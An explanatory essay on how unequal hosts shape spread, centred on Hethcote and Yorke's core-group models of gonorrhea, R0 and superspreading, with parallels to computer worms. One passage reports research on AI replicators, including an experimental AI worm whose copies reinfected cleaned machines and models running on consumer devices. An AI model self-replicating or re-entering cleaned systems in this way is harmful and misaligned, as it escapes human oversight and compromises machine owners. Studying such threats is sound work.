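# Core groups, the 20/80 rule and superspreading: how unequal hosts shape the spread of infections, computer worms and AI replicators

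## Reproduction numbers and the trouble with the average host

Epidemiology studies how diseases spread through populations. Its mathematics needs little biology, so the same equations work for bacteria and for computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. The equations do need a host, meaning anything an infection can occupy and spread from, such as a person, an animal, a household or a computer. Real hosts differ a great deal. Some people have one sexual partner in ten years while others have a dozen in one year, and some computers sit behind a firewall while others still use their factory password.

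Three ideas about this inequality recur in the literature, and writers often conflate them. The core group, which comes from models of gonorrhea, is a small group whose members catch and transmit infection so often that the infection would die out without them. The 20/80 rule is the empirical finding that removing the 20% of hosts that contribute most to transmission reduces an infection's capacity to spread by at least 80%. Superspreading occurs when a few infected hosts or events cause most new infections, while most infected hosts cause few or none. All three ideas describe departures from an average, so the average needs to be explained first.

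### R0 and its threshold

The average in question is the basic reproduction number, written R0. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz (2006), in *Moving beyond averages*, define it as the expected number of new infections that a typical infected individual causes when everyone else is still susceptible. If R0 is 2, one case leads to 2, then 4, then 8, until susceptible hosts begin to run short. If R0 is 0.8, 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and the chain peters out after roughly 400 further cases. The threshold lies at 1, and spread can sustain itself only above it. (Even then an outbreak that starts from a single case can fail by luck, if that one host happens to infect nobody.)

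When all hosts are identical, R0 is the rate at which an infected host contacts others, multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits the infection and by how long the infection lasts. Suppose every host meets two others a week, one contact in four transmits, and an infection lasts four weeks. Then R0 = 2 × 1/4 × 4 = 2. A treatment that ended infections in less than two weeks would bring R0 below 1, and so would any measure that more than halved the contact rate or the chance of transmission.

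The weeks cancel in that multiplication, so R0 is a pure number. *The Basic Reproduction Number*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, corrects the common mistake of calling it a rate. R0 measures how many successors an infection produces, not how quickly it produces them, so an infection that takes ten years to produce two successors has the same R0 as one that takes a day.

R0 also describes only the start of an outbreak. Once the infection is common, some contacts are with hosts that already have it, and these cause no new infections. Each infected host then infects, on average, R0 times the fraction of hosts still susceptible. In the example, when half of all hosts carry the infection, each infected host infects one other instead of two, and the number of infected hosts stays constant.

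### Infections that a host can catch again

Whether it stays steady depends on immunity. Someone who recovers from measles cannot normally catch it again, so an epidemic uses up its supply of susceptible people. But for gonorrhea, Hethcote and Yorke (1984) report in *Background and Basic Concepts*, the opening chapter of their monograph on the disease, that none of the body's immune defenses consistently prevents reinfection. This may be because the bacterium's surface varies so much. Researchers could distinguish about 1,000 strains by their pili, the hairlike appendages that the bacterium uses to cling to tissue. Modelers call this an SIS model, because hosts go from susceptible to infectious and, once cured, back to susceptible.

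The simplest version, in the monograph's second chapter, *A Simple Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics*, treats all hosts as identical. It needs one equation:

dI/dt = λI(1 − I) − I/d

Here I is the fraction of hosts infected at a given moment, d is the average length of an infection in days, and λ is the number of contacts per day that would transmit the infection if the other host were susceptible. The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. Since λ is the product of the first two factors of R0, R0 is λ × d. If R0 is 1 or less, the infection dies out. If R0 is greater than 1, the infected fraction settles at 1 − 1/R0, where new infections and recoveries balance.

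Hethcote and Yorke estimated R0 for gonorrhea from a natural experiment. In the early 1970s the United States began to test large numbers of women for the disease. By 1975 the program was discovering about 10% of all infections in women, and the trend in reported cases suggested that it had cut new infections in men by 20%. If it also cut new infections in women by 20% and shortened the average infection by 10%, the number of people infected at any one time would fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its old level. In the model, shortening infections by 10% lowers R0 by 10%, which produces a fall of that size only if R0 was originally 1.40. Hethcote and Yorke call the estimate crude, and it assumes that the program found infected women at random. With an R0 of 1.40 and infections that last a month, cases of a new strain would double every 1.7 months.

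Like people cured of gonorrhea, unpatched computers can be infected again. The Code Red worm of 2001, which attacked web servers, lived only in a machine's working memory, so a reboot removed it. But the rebooted machine was as vulnerable as before, according to *Code Red*, an account by the internet-measurement group CAIDA. CERT/CC, a computer-security response center, rated the likelihood of reinfection as quite high because the worm was spreading so fast. Mirai, later malware that took over internet-connected devices, behaved the same way. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells owners to reboot the device offline and replace its default password before reconnecting it, because otherwise Mirai could quickly return.

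The parallel between gonorrhea and computer infections is limited because a software patch works as a vaccine against the flaw it repairs, whereas Hethcote and Yorke had no gonorrhea vaccine to include in their models. Until its owner installs the patch, though, a computer can be reinfected after it is cleaned, just as a person can catch gonorrhea again after treatment. The most exposed hosts tend to catch an infection early. If recovery makes them immune, they then drop out of the epidemic, but if it doesn't, they catch the infection again, and a small set of hosts can keep it going for years.

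The same vocabulary applies to an AI replicator, which is an AI system that copies itself, or the software that runs it, to other machines, where the copies can do the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) divides a copy into the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produced), the harness (the surrounding software that lets the model issue commands) and the prompt that sets its task. Copying the weights is easy and exact, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) notes. But the copy depends on its new machine, much as a virus depends on a cell, for storage, enough memory and processing power to run the weights, and a network connection to reach the next target. The open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested needed one or two data-center graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each.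 A machine with a GPU large enough to run the replicator's own language model is called a GPU host. Machines without a GPU can still take part. In the experimental worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), copies on such machines forwarded their reasoning to GPU hosts, and the design allowed surviving copies to break back into cleaned machines. A replicator does not strictly need data-center hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) studied commercial internet-connected devices and found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on 8 of the 9 hardware types tried, though it expects that such a replicator might need days to double in number.

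### Catching and passing on

Every infected host caught the infection from another host and can pass it on. While an infection holds steady, each infected host infects one other on average. Individual hosts can differ from the average in susceptibility or infectiousness. Susceptibility is how readily a host becomes infected, and infectiousness is how many others it infects once infected, both relative to the average host. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* makes the same distinction and attributes both kinds of difference to a mixture of behavior, biology and environment.

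Gonorrhea provides examples of each. In the estimates that Hethcote and Yorke collected, men are more infectious per contact and women are more susceptible. An infectious man infects a susceptible woman in 50 to 70% of single sexual exposures, while an infectious woman infects a susceptible man in 20 to 30%.

Gonorrhea in men is a more striking case, and it concerns infectiousness alone. Most infected men notice symptoms within days and seek treatment, and only about 5% of new infections in men cause no symptoms. Yet men without symptoms made up an estimated 60 to 80% of the men infected at any one time, and so accounted for a similar share of transmission from men. For both estimates to hold, an infection without symptoms must last roughly 30 to 75 times as long as one with symptoms. Nothing suggests that the men without symptoms caught gonorrhea more easily than others.

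A host with many partners, by contrast, is more likely both to catch an infection and to pass it on, because each partner is another possible source and another possible victim. *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes* simulated the spread of SARS-CoV-2 through a synthetic Belgian population and found that variation in infectiousness and variation in contact behavior had different effects on the epidemic.

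Differences of this kind can also make the calculation of R0 wrong. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues point out that modelers commonly multiply the average contact rate by the average chance of transmission and the average duration, which gives the wrong answer whenever the three are correlated. Suppose the hosts in the earlier example fall into two equal halves. Hosts in the first half meet one other a week and stay infected for two weeks, while hosts in the second meet three a week and stay infected for six. The average contact rate is still two a week and the average duration four weeks, so with a 1/4 chance of transmission the product of the averages is still 2. But a host in the first half infects 1 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 others and a host in the second infects 3 × 1/4 × 6 = 4.5, and the average of those is 2.5. This average assumes that both halves are equally likely to catch the infection, but hosts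 with three times the contacts would probably catch it more often.

### Measuring inequality

Comparing populations requires a measure of how unequal their hosts are. The usual starting point is the variance, which is the average squared difference between the number of others each host would infect and the mean of those numbers.

| Infections caused by each host | Mean | Variance | CV² |
|---|---|---|---|
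| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

In the middle row, four hosts lie 1 below the mean and one lies 4 above it. The squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 20, and a fifth of that is 4.

Variance changes with the units. Counting a host's contacts per year instead of per month multiplies every figure by 12 and the variance by 144, although the hosts are no more unequal than before. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean removes this effect and gives the squared coefficient of variation, or CV², which for the middle row is 4 / 2² = 1. The formula for R0 also uses CV² to measure inequality, and Jones (2019) works through this relationship for HIV among people with different numbers of sexual partners.

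A CV² of 0 means identical hosts. There is no fixed upper limit, but if a fraction p of hosts did all the transmitting in equal shares, CV² would be 1/p − 1, which is 4 when one host in five transmits, as in the bottom row, and 9 when one in ten does. Real infections reach this range. Pozderac and Skinner (2021), in *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA*, estimated that early in the pandemic the standard deviation of infectiousness (the square root of the variance) was at least about 3.2 times the mean, which makes CV² about 10 or more. On their estimate, the most infectious 10% of people caused over 81% of new cases. They inferred this from differences in how fast cases grew across subpopulations, without tracing who infected whom, so the figure depends on their model.

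All three rows of the table have the same mean, so a model built on the mean alone would treat them as identical. The table also shows only how many others each host infects, not how likely each host is to catch the infection. In the middle row, the host that infects six others might catch the infection as rarely as its neighbors do, or it might always catch it first.

Gonorrhea shows how poorly a model of identical hosts can fit the facts. With R0 at 1.40, the model implies that 29% of the population would be infected without screening, and about 21% with it. American programs were testing more than 8 million sexually active women a year, in age groups where gonorrhea was present, and only 4 to 5% of the tests came back positive. Hethcote and Yorke had allowed for this mismatch. They write that their simple model can represent only people at high risk who transmit efficiently, and that it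 doesn't show how many such people there are. Those people would also be the most likely to catch gonorrhea, so they would be overrepresented among the infected, and the "typical infected individual" in the definition of R0 would be very different from the average member of the population.

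## The core group in models of gonorrhea

In the early 1970s, American health officials commonly saw gonorrhea as a problem for the whole population. They assumed that a large reservoir of infected women without symptoms was driving the epidemic, so the national screening program aimed to test as many women as possible. According to *A Simple Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics*, reported cases rose every year from 1957 to 1975 and roughly quadrupled after 1960. In 1976 a news article in *Scientific American* described the increase as exponential. Reported cases then leveled off, and the reason was not obvious.

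### Too few infections to stop the growth

An infection with an R0 above 1 grows until something limits it. Since gonorrhea leaves no useful immunity, *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group*, the fourth chapter of Hethcote and Yorke's monograph, identifies preemption as the only possible limit. Preemption is the loss of a possible transmission because the contacted host is already infected. An infected person can pick up a second strain, but that doesn't add to the number of people infected. In the model of identical hosts, preemption stops growth at 29%.

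The national figures were far below 29%. Hethcote and Yorke put the true number of cases at about 2 million a year, in a population at risk of about 20 million. If each infection lasts a month, about 167,000 people have gonorrhea at any one time, or 0.8% of those at risk. With fewer than one contact in a hundred wasted on someone already infected, new infections can balance recoveries only if R0 is about 1.008. Almost any additional control effort would then eliminate the disease. By this calculation, the screening program alone should have eliminated gonorrhea from the United States, but it hadn't.

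Hethcote and Yorke had good reason to think that gonorrhea was close to equilibrium, not still climbing slowly toward a higher limit. In their simple model, the level of gonorrhea moves half the remaining distance to its equilibrium every 1.7 months. Real case counts also responded quickly. They rose about four weeks after Christmas and New Year's Day, when most clinics close, and soon fell again. On this view, the long rise of the 1960s followed changes in conditions such as sexual behavior and the number of young adults. (The 18 to 24 age group grew by a factor of 1.7 between 1960 and 1975.) The disease stayed close to equilibrium throughout the rise, so something must have been limiting its spread.

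Yorke, Hethcote and Nold (1978), in *Dynamics and Control of the Transmission of Gonorrhea*, concluded that a sexually active core population keeps gonorrhea going and that preemption limits the disease within that core. The 0.8% infected is an average over people with very different habits. If the share is much higher in some small subgroup, its members will often have contact with people who already have gonorrhea, and the number of infections there will stop growing even though hardly anyone else is infected.

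The 1984 chapter defines the core as all groups in which at least 20% of people are infected. As a rough calculation, if half of the 167,000 infected people belong to the core and 20% of its members are infected, it has about 417,000 members, or 2% of the population at risk. Hethcote and Yorke did not think the core had a sharp boundary. A real population contains many groups with different levels of activity, but they used two because two are easy to think about and calculate with.

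### A model with two groups

Hethcote and Yorke's core-noncore model has one core member for every 50 other people. Everyone in the model is sexually active. Core members have a new partner every 5 days and noncore members every 50 days. Infections last 25 days on average in both groups, and an infected person always infects a new partner who is susceptible. An infected core member therefore has an average of 25/5 = 5 new partners while infected, and an infected noncore member has 25/50 = 0.5. Hethcote and Yorke call these averages the contact numbers of the two groups.

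To calculate R0 one also has to know who meets whom. The model uses proportionate mixing, the assumption that contacts fall on each group in proportion to that group's share of all contacts. For every 10 encounters that one core member has, the 50 noncore members have one each, or 50 in total. The core's share is therefore 10/60, or one sixth, and everybody's partners, including those of core members, come from the core one time in six. The average contact number is

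R0 = (1/6 × 5) + (5/6 × 0.5) = 1.25

The weights are shares of encounters rather than of people, because infection spreads through encounters. *A Refined Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics*, the monograph's third chapter, proves that under proportionate mixing this weighted average must exceed 1 for gonorrhea to persist. Here it is 1.25, so gonorrhea persists. In a population of identical people with the same average number of partners, R0 would be 0.59 and the infection would die out.

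How many people does it infect? Let h be the chance that a new partner is infected, k the contact number of a group, and E the fraction of the group infected at equilibrium. New infections balance recoveries when

k × h × (1 − E) = E

The left side is the number of encounters a member has during an infection of average length, multiplied by the chance that the partner is infected and by the fraction of members who can still catch the infection. One in six partners comes from the core, so h also equals one sixth of E for the core plus five sixths of E for the noncore. The only positive value of h that satisfies these equations is about 0.078, and the other values can be calculated from it.

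| | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 2% | 98% |
| Days between new partners | 5 | 50 |
| Contact number | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of encounters | 17% | 83% |
| Infected at equilibrium | 28% | 3.8% |
| Share of all cases | 13% | 87% |
| Share of infections caused | 60% | 40% |

The last two rows matter most. At equilibrium about 8% of everyone's partners already have gonorrhea, so preemption reduces the contact numbers slightly, to 4.6 for an infected core member and 0.46 for an infected noncore member. Of every hundred cases, 13 are in the core, and they cause 13 × 4.6, or about 60, of the next hundred infections. The other 87 cases cause about 40.

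In the model, core members have ten times as many partners as noncore members and are about 7.5 times as likely to be infected, so they cause 75 times as many infections per person. The figure would be 100 if the likelihood of infection rose in proportion to the number of partners, but preemption is strong within the core.

In the model, over half of all infections pass from a core member to a noncore member, and only about 8% pass between two core members. This may explain why "everybody's problem" seemed reasonable. Anyone who counted patients would find that seven in eight were people with an ordinary number of partners, most of whom infected nobody else.

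The 60% is a calculation rather than a measurement, and it depends on parameter values that Hethcote and Yorke chose. With those values, 4.2% of the whole population is infected, about five times their national estimate. The model also ignores the differences between women and men, which they included in a later version with eight groups. Still, it shows that a tenfold difference in the number of partners is enough for a group of 2% to plausibly account for most of the transmission.

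### Immunizing the core

A group can cause most infections without being necessary for the disease to persist. Hethcote and Yorke argue that gonorrhea does depend on its core, using the following thought experiment, which doesn't rely on the model's parameter values.

1. Outside the core only about 1% of people are infected, so preemption there is negligible. Noncore members infect practically as many noncore people as they would if everyone were susceptible.
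2. The number of noncore cases is steady, so on average one new noncore case replaces each old one.
3. Core members cause some of those new cases.
4. Noncore members must therefore cause fewer than one new noncore case each.
5. Now cure every core member and make them all permanently immune. The only transmission left is between noncore members, at fewer than one new case per old case, and the infection dies out.

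Hethcote and Yorke conclude that the core causes all cases, directly or indirectly. If core members were immune, the disease would die out quickly with their parameter values. An infected noncore member has an average of 0.5 contacts, and one in six of these would be with an immune core member. That would leave 0.42 contacts, and the number of cases would halve about every 30 days.

The argument can fail at step 4. If noncore members found a new partner every 20 days instead of every 50, with everything else in the model unchanged, their contact number would be 1.25. Before immunization, the core would look much like a core, with 59% of its members infected, compared with 27% of noncore members, and each core member causing about nine times as many infections as a noncore member. But after the core was immunized, each noncore case would still infect 1.16 other noncore people at first, and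 gonorrhea would settle at about 14% of the noncore, half its earlier level.

The first premise rules this case out, since 27% is far above 1%. We don't need to know the noncore contact number, which would be hard to measure, because in a steady state step 4 holds whenever the core's share of the infections in noncore people is larger than the fraction of noncore people who are infected. If 1% of the noncore is infected, the core has to cause only a little more than 1% of noncore infections. If 4 to 5% is infected, as American screening programs found among women, the core still has to cause only a little more than 4 to 5%.

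The argument still has two weaknesses. First, it treats the noncore as uniform, but a second pocket of heavy transmission hidden there could keep the infection going. Hethcote and Yorke avoid this problem by defining the core to include every heavily infected group, but a health department would have to find all of those groups. Second, people move in and out of the core. St. John and Curran of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), whom Hethcote and Yorke quote, wrote in 1978 that membership of high-risk groups changes constantly as people's sexual behavior changes. Immunizing this year's core does not protect the susceptible people who join it next year.

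A disease that could sustain itself in more than one group would need a different kind of core. In *Identifying a sufficient core group for trachoma transmission*, Lietman, Deiner and colleagues (2018) calculated the size of the smallest "sufficient" group, meaning one whose removal from transmission would eliminate trachoma, an eye infection that people can catch repeatedly. They fitted a model to an Ethiopian trial in which an infected adult infected only 0.28 other adults, and the smallest sufficient group was 64% of the children and no adults. They also modeled a hypothetical community in which children alone or adults alone could sustain the infection. Any sufficient group then had to include both children and adults, and the smallest was 45% of the population.

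### What the definition requires

By definition, a core group is small, its members both catch and transmit infection very often, and the infection depends on them. A group that meets only two of these conditions is not a core group.

In the core-noncore model with proportionate mixing, immunizing either group would end the infection, so this effect alone doesn't identify the core. If the noncore were immune, an infected core member would infect only 0.83 core members on average, because only one in six of their five contacts is with another core member. The core is distinguished by its small size, at 2% of the population.

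A small group isn't necessarily a core group either. If everyone were identical and R0 were 1.25, immunizing slightly more than a fifth of the population at random would end the infection. We wouldn't call those people a core group, because they catch and transmit the infection no more often than everyone else. In the 20-day example, the hosts with a partner every 5 days are few, often infected and highly infectious, but they aren't a core group because the infection survives without them.

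Lietman and colleagues define a core group by removal alone, and say this is stricter than the common use of the term for people who play a disproportionate role. Their definition is also looser in one respect, because the core doesn't have to be a distinct kind of person. In their Ethiopian model, the smallest core for trachoma is 32% of the population, and the children in it are no different from the children left out. It is still sensible to calculate this number when planning how many people to treat.

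The definition of the core also depends on the infection. Gonorrhea needs a core to persist because each infection is short. If infections in the core-noncore model lasted 250 days instead of 25, the noncore contact number would be 5, so the noncore, who have a new partner every 50 days, could sustain the infection by themselves. *Gini coefficients for measuring the distribution of sexually transmitted infections* explains that a short infection needs a high rate of partner change, so it concentrates in a small, very active subgroup, while a long one such as human papillomavirus spreads more evenly. *Determinants of STD epidemics* (Aral, 2002) accordingly suggests that the behavior of core groups may matter more for gonorrhea, and the behavior of the general population more for HIV and genital herpes.

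### One term for several things

In 1978 a World Health Organization scientific group reported that the idea of a large reservoir of symptomless women had fallen out of favor in the United States, and that control decisions were now based on the concept of core transmitters. The term became popular, and its meaning broadened. Thomas and Tucker complained in 1996 that researchers were applying it to people who were often infected, to people who infected many others and to places with many cases. These categories overlap, but fitting one of them does not show that a group is necessary for the infection to persist.

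People who are often infected are the easiest to find, because clinics keep records. St. John and Curran considered patients with repeated infections within three to six months to be "clearly part of the core". They cited a study by Brooks, Darrow and Day of 7,347 patients at venereal disease clinics. The 492 patients with repeated infections accounted for 29.4% of clinic cases and 21.6% of all cases in the county.

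That concentration of cases is impressive, but it concerns catching gonorrhea rather than passing it on. Someone whose only partner never gets treatment can be reinfected repeatedly without infecting anyone new. Even in the core-noncore model, repeated infection is a weaker sign of core membership than St. John and Curran supposed. A cured core member catches gonorrhea again after about two months on average, and a noncore member after about 21 months. But the noncore has so many more cases that it would account for slightly over half of the patients reinfected within three months. The model overstates how common gonorrhea is outside the core, so the noncore's true share was probably lower, though unlikely to have been negligible.

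Recorded rates of quick reinfection vary a lot. In *Epidemiology and antimicrobial resistance profile of Neisseria gonorrhoeae in Catalonia, Spain, 2016–2019*, reinfections made up 12.2% of 14,251 cases. Only 412 reinfections, about 3% of all cases, came within six months of the first episode. But clinics record only the infections they diagnose, so these figures probably understate how often people catch gonorrhea again.

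The opposite problem arises with people who infect many others. The men without symptoms described earlier stood out only in their infectiousness. If chance largely determines whether an infection causes symptoms, these men aren't a group in the relevant sense, because a man who has an infection without symptoms this year may have one with symptoms next year, and nobody could have picked him out in advance.

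Some field studies came closer to the original idea by looking for small groups in which about 20% of people were infected. One found gonorrhea in 20% of women arrested for prostitution in Atlanta, and another found it in 27% of street prostitutes in a different city. A study of possible core members in a small community attributed 27% of infections to 3% of the population. Hethcote and Yorke, who collected these results, treated them as evidence about who might belong to the core. The infection rates are about what the model requires, but they don't show how much gonorrhea the same cities would have had without these women. Women whom the police arrest also may not be typical of sex workers.

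Researchers can also choose candidates for the core too narrowly. They often equate it with sex workers, but *Remodelling core group theory* (Watts, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2010), a paper about HIV, points out that some of the men who organize or police sex work regularly have sex with sex workers too. Aral reserves the term for people who have many partners and are connected to one another through sex. The definition in the 1984 chapter doesn't require such connections, and core members in its model meet each other no more often than proportionate mixing implies. But if half of a core member's partners in the model came from the core, instead of a sixth, each infected member would infect up to 2.5 others in the core, which could then sustain gonorrhea on its own.

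### Maps of cases

The best-known field evidence is geographic. Rothenberg (1983) mapped reported gonorrhea in New York State outside New York City from 1975 to 1980. Cases were concentrated in city centers, and incidence fell in successive rings around them. The risk in the central areas was 19.8 times the state's background rate for men and 15.9 times for women, and in some census tracts it was 40 times the background rate. These were densely populated, poor neighborhoods. In some of them, the infected share of the population appeared to approach 20%, the level the models had postulated.

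Rothenberg presented the maps as an empirical demonstration of core group transmission. They are what one would expect if a core existed and its members lived near one another, and his data on patients' contacts suggested that sexual contact also clustered geographically. But a map of cases shows where infected people live. It would look much the same if a few residents infected many of their neighbors, or if many residents had moderately more partners than average and poor access to treatment, so that their infections lasted longer. In the first situation, most people in the high-rate tract would be outside the core, and in the second, the tract might have no distinct core.

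*Geographic identification of high gonorrhea transmission areas in Baltimore, Maryland* notes that earlier work may have identified the broad sexual networks of a heavily infected population but missed the high-transmission networks within them. The study examined 32,454 cases reported between 1994 and 1999 and found eight clusters that the age and racial makeup of neighborhoods couldn't explain, though it still located cases by home address. *Sexually transmitted disease core theory* (2011) used 23 years of syphilis reports from San Francisco to separate core areas from outbreak areas, which can't be done with a map of a single year.

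### The core group in recent research

Modelers still use the idea, mostly in its original form. *A systematic review to identify research gaps in studies modeling MenB vaccinations* describes gonorrhea modeling as largely influenced by Hethcote and Yorke's core groups. *Estimating the undetected burden and the likelihood of strain persistence* models drug-resistant gonorrhea in Massachusetts, dividing people by their gender, their partners' gender, and whether they change partners at a high or low rate. Modelers usually include a high-activity group to represent unequal rates of partner change, and including one does not show that gonorrhea would die out without that group.

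Other models don't divide the population into a core group and everyone else. *The Influence of Epidemiologic Context on the Success of Partner Notification Programs* (Rönn, Chesson and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,000 men who have sex with men as a network of individuals with regular, casual and one-off partners. About 47% of the men could have one-off partners, and the model assigned this trait independently of how many other partners a man had, so no 2% of the population formed a separate core. Partner notification still brought larger benefits to men with more partners.

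Genetic sequencing provides evidence that Hethcote and Yorke could not have had. It identifies infections with closely related bacteria, which may belong to the same chain of transmission. In *Longitudinal genomic analysis of Neisseria gonorrhoeae transmission dynamics in Australia*, Taouk, Taiaroa and colleagues (2024) compared 5,881 samples collected in the state of Victoria between 2017 and 2021. They found 233 clusters of three or more closely related infections, eleven of which spanned the entire study period of four and a half years. The clusters' growth rates varied more during the COVID-19 restrictions, which implies that a small number of clusters were driving transmission.

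A core group would produce long-lived chains of transmission, but such chains do not prove that one exists. A cluster is a lineage of bacteria, and the people who carry it may change completely over four years. The samples also covered only 19% of reported cases. Among people in the large clusters, women had almost three times the odds of men of belonging to one that lasted more than two years. This result is the hardest to reconcile with a simple picture of the core, because gay and bisexual men made up over 90% of the men whose sexual behavior was on record and might be expected to account for most of the lasting chains. Taouk and colleagues suggest that infections without symptoms and poor access to testing may explain it, which would make the duration of infection as important as the number of partners.

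## Why differences between hosts raise R0, and when they do not

In the core-noncore model of gonorrhea, R0 is 1.25, compared with 0.59 in a population of identical people with the same average number of partners. The two populations have the same total number of encounters, chance of transmission and length of infection, but they differ in who catches the infection.

### Why contacts count twice

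Suppose hosts differ only in their contact rate, c. Each contact transmits with probability b, and each infection lasts for a time D. While nearly all hosts are still susceptible, an infected host with contact rate c infects bDc others. If all hosts were equally likely to catch the infection, the average would be bD times the mean of c, the same R0 as if every host had the mean contact rate.

But they aren't equally likely to catch it. Under proportionate mixing, a host with ten times the contact rate of another receives ten times as many contacts, so it is ten times as likely to be the next one infected. To average over newly infected hosts, we have to weight each host by its share of all contacts, which is c divided by the sum of everyone's c. This gives

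R0 = bD × (mean of c²) / (mean of c)

The contact rate enters squared because it counts once when a host catches the infection and again when the host passes it on. The mean of c² is the variance of c plus the square of its mean. Substituting this gives

R0 = (R0 of identical hosts) × (1 + CV²)

In the gonorrhea model, one person in 51 has 5 partners over an infection of average length, and the other 50 have 0.5 each. The mean is (5 + 25)/51 = 0.588, and the mean of the squares is (25 + 12.5)/51 = 0.735. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.25, as before. The variance is 0.735 − 0.588² = 0.389, so CV² is 0.389/0.346 = 1.125. Multiplying the mean by 1 + CV² gives 0.588 × 2.125, which is again 1.25.

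The formula is old and uncontroversial. May (2006), in *Network structure and the biology of populations*, calls the R0 of identical hosts the incorrect estimate one would get by treating an unequal population as homogeneous. He adds that large differences in HIV between places can result from differences in the tail of the distribution of contacts, which are hard to measure. For example, if everyone in a town has one partner a year, CV² is 0. If one resident in a thousand has 100 partners a year instead, the mean rises by only about 10%, but the mean of the squares becomes eleven times as large, and R0 becomes ten times as large. A survey of a few hundred people would probably miss all such residents.

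The same weighting changes R0 in the earlier example, where members of one half of the population each infect 0.5 others and members of the other half each infect 4.5. Hosts in the second half have three times the contact rate of those in the first, so they catch three quarters of all infections. R0 is therefore 1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 4.5 = 3.5, compared with 2.5 from the plain average.

The argument that differences in contact rate raise R0 assumes that hosts keep the same contact rate from the time they catch the infection until they pass it on. If people's activity changed at random between the two, someone who had many contacts last month would be more likely to be infected but no more likely to pass the infection on now, and R0 would fall back to the value for identical hosts. The assumption is probably reasonable for an infection that lasts a month, but more doubtful for one that lasts ten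 years.

### When susceptibility and infectiousness differ

Contact rate is special because it affects susceptibility and infectiousness equally. Other traits may affect only one of them, or may push them in opposite directions. El Khalifi (2026), in *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models*, lets the two vary in any combination. If we scale each so that its average over all hosts is 1, then

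R0 = (R0 of identical hosts) × (mean of susceptibility × infectiousness)

As before, a host's susceptibility determines its share of new infections, and its infectiousness determines how many infections it then causes. If both traits are scaled to have a mean of 1, the mean of their product is 1 plus their covariance. The covariance is positive if hosts that are above average in one trait tend to be above average in the other. When the traits are identical, their covariance is CV², which gives the earlier formula.

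Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks*, derive the same result and state that it holds only if the kind of host infected does not depend on the kind of host that infected it. Proportionate mixing satisfies this condition.

In this example, 10% of hosts have an infectiousness of 5.5 and the other 90% have 0.5, so the average is 1. These values are the same in all three rows of the table, and only susceptibility changes.

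| Susceptibility of the infectious 10% | Susceptibility of the rest | Share of infections the 10% catch | Share of infections the 10% cause | Multiplier of R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 93% | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 55% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1% | 10% | 0.55 |

In the top row, the infectious hosts catch 55% of infections, so the multiplier is 0.55 × 5.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 3.25. In the middle row, they catch 10%, the same as their share of the population, so the average newly infected host is as infectious as the average host. In the bottom row, they are well protected and catch 1%. Nearly every case is then a host that infects few others, so R0 falls to about half its value for identical hosts. If R0 would be 1.5 with identical hosts, it is 4.9, 1.5 and 0.8 in the three populations.

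Whether variation between hosts raises R0, lowers it or leaves it unchanged depends on the correlation between catching the infection and passing it on. In the middle row, a tenth of the hosts cause more than half of all infections, yet R0 is no higher than if all hosts were alike. Men with symptomless gonorrhea are probably a real example of this. Variation of this kind does still affect the chance that an outbreak dies out early.

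Negative correlations are probably rarer, though El Khalifi suggests that partial immunity, targeted interventions and changes in behavior could produce them. When a hospital vaccinates its nurses first, for example, it protects people who would otherwise infect many patients. In *Heterogeneities in the transmission of infectious agents* (1997), Woolhouse, Dye and colleagues assume a perfect positive correlation when they calculate R0 from contact rates, and argue that any further differences between hosts will lower R0 only if they are negatively correlated with those rates. They treat the result as an upper estimate for worms that spread through freshwater snails, where the route from person to snail differs from the route back.

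The correlation also affects what an observer sees first. El Khalifi notes that R0 depends on what one means by a typical infected host. A first case picked at random causes only as many infections as the average host would, but highly susceptible hosts are overrepresented among later cases. In the top row of the table, with an identical-host R0 of 0.8, a randomly chosen first case infects 0.8 others on average, so the infection looks unable to spread. But the cases it causes infect 2.6 others each.

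### When the core mixes with itself

Proportionate mixing is a convenient assumption, but people choose their partners and may prefer others like themselves. In the gonorrhea model, a change in mixing changes R0 even though the contact numbers stay at 5 for the core and 0.5 for everyone else.

Suppose that half of a core member's partners come from the core, instead of a sixth. An infected core member then infects 2.5 core members and 2.5 others. For the number of encounters between the groups to balance, a tenth of noncore members' partners must come from the core, so an infected noncore member infects 0.05 core members and 0.45 others. Starting with a single core case, the next three generations have 5, 13.8 and 35.6 cases. The growth per generation soon settles at a factor of 2.56. Bootsma and colleagues define R0 as this eventual growth factor for any pattern of mixing.

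R0 is still an average over newly infected hosts. With self-mixing, the core makes up 46% of early cases, up from 17% under proportionate mixing, so R0 is 0.46 × 5 + 0.54 × 0.5, or about 2.56. Self-mixing raises R0 because it keeps the infection among hosts that transmit it well.

What happens later depends on preemption. *A Refined Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics* gives a theorem that covers any pattern of mixing, provided that no part of the population is completely cut off from the rest. Either the infection dies out from every starting level, or it settles at a single equilibrium that doesn't depend on where it started. Applying the model to four patterns of mixing gives these results:

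| Core members' partners who are also in the core | R0 | Core infected | Noncore infected | Everyone infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One sixth (proportionate) | 1.25 | 28% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Half | 2.56 | 63% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| All | 5 | 80% | 0% | 1.6% |

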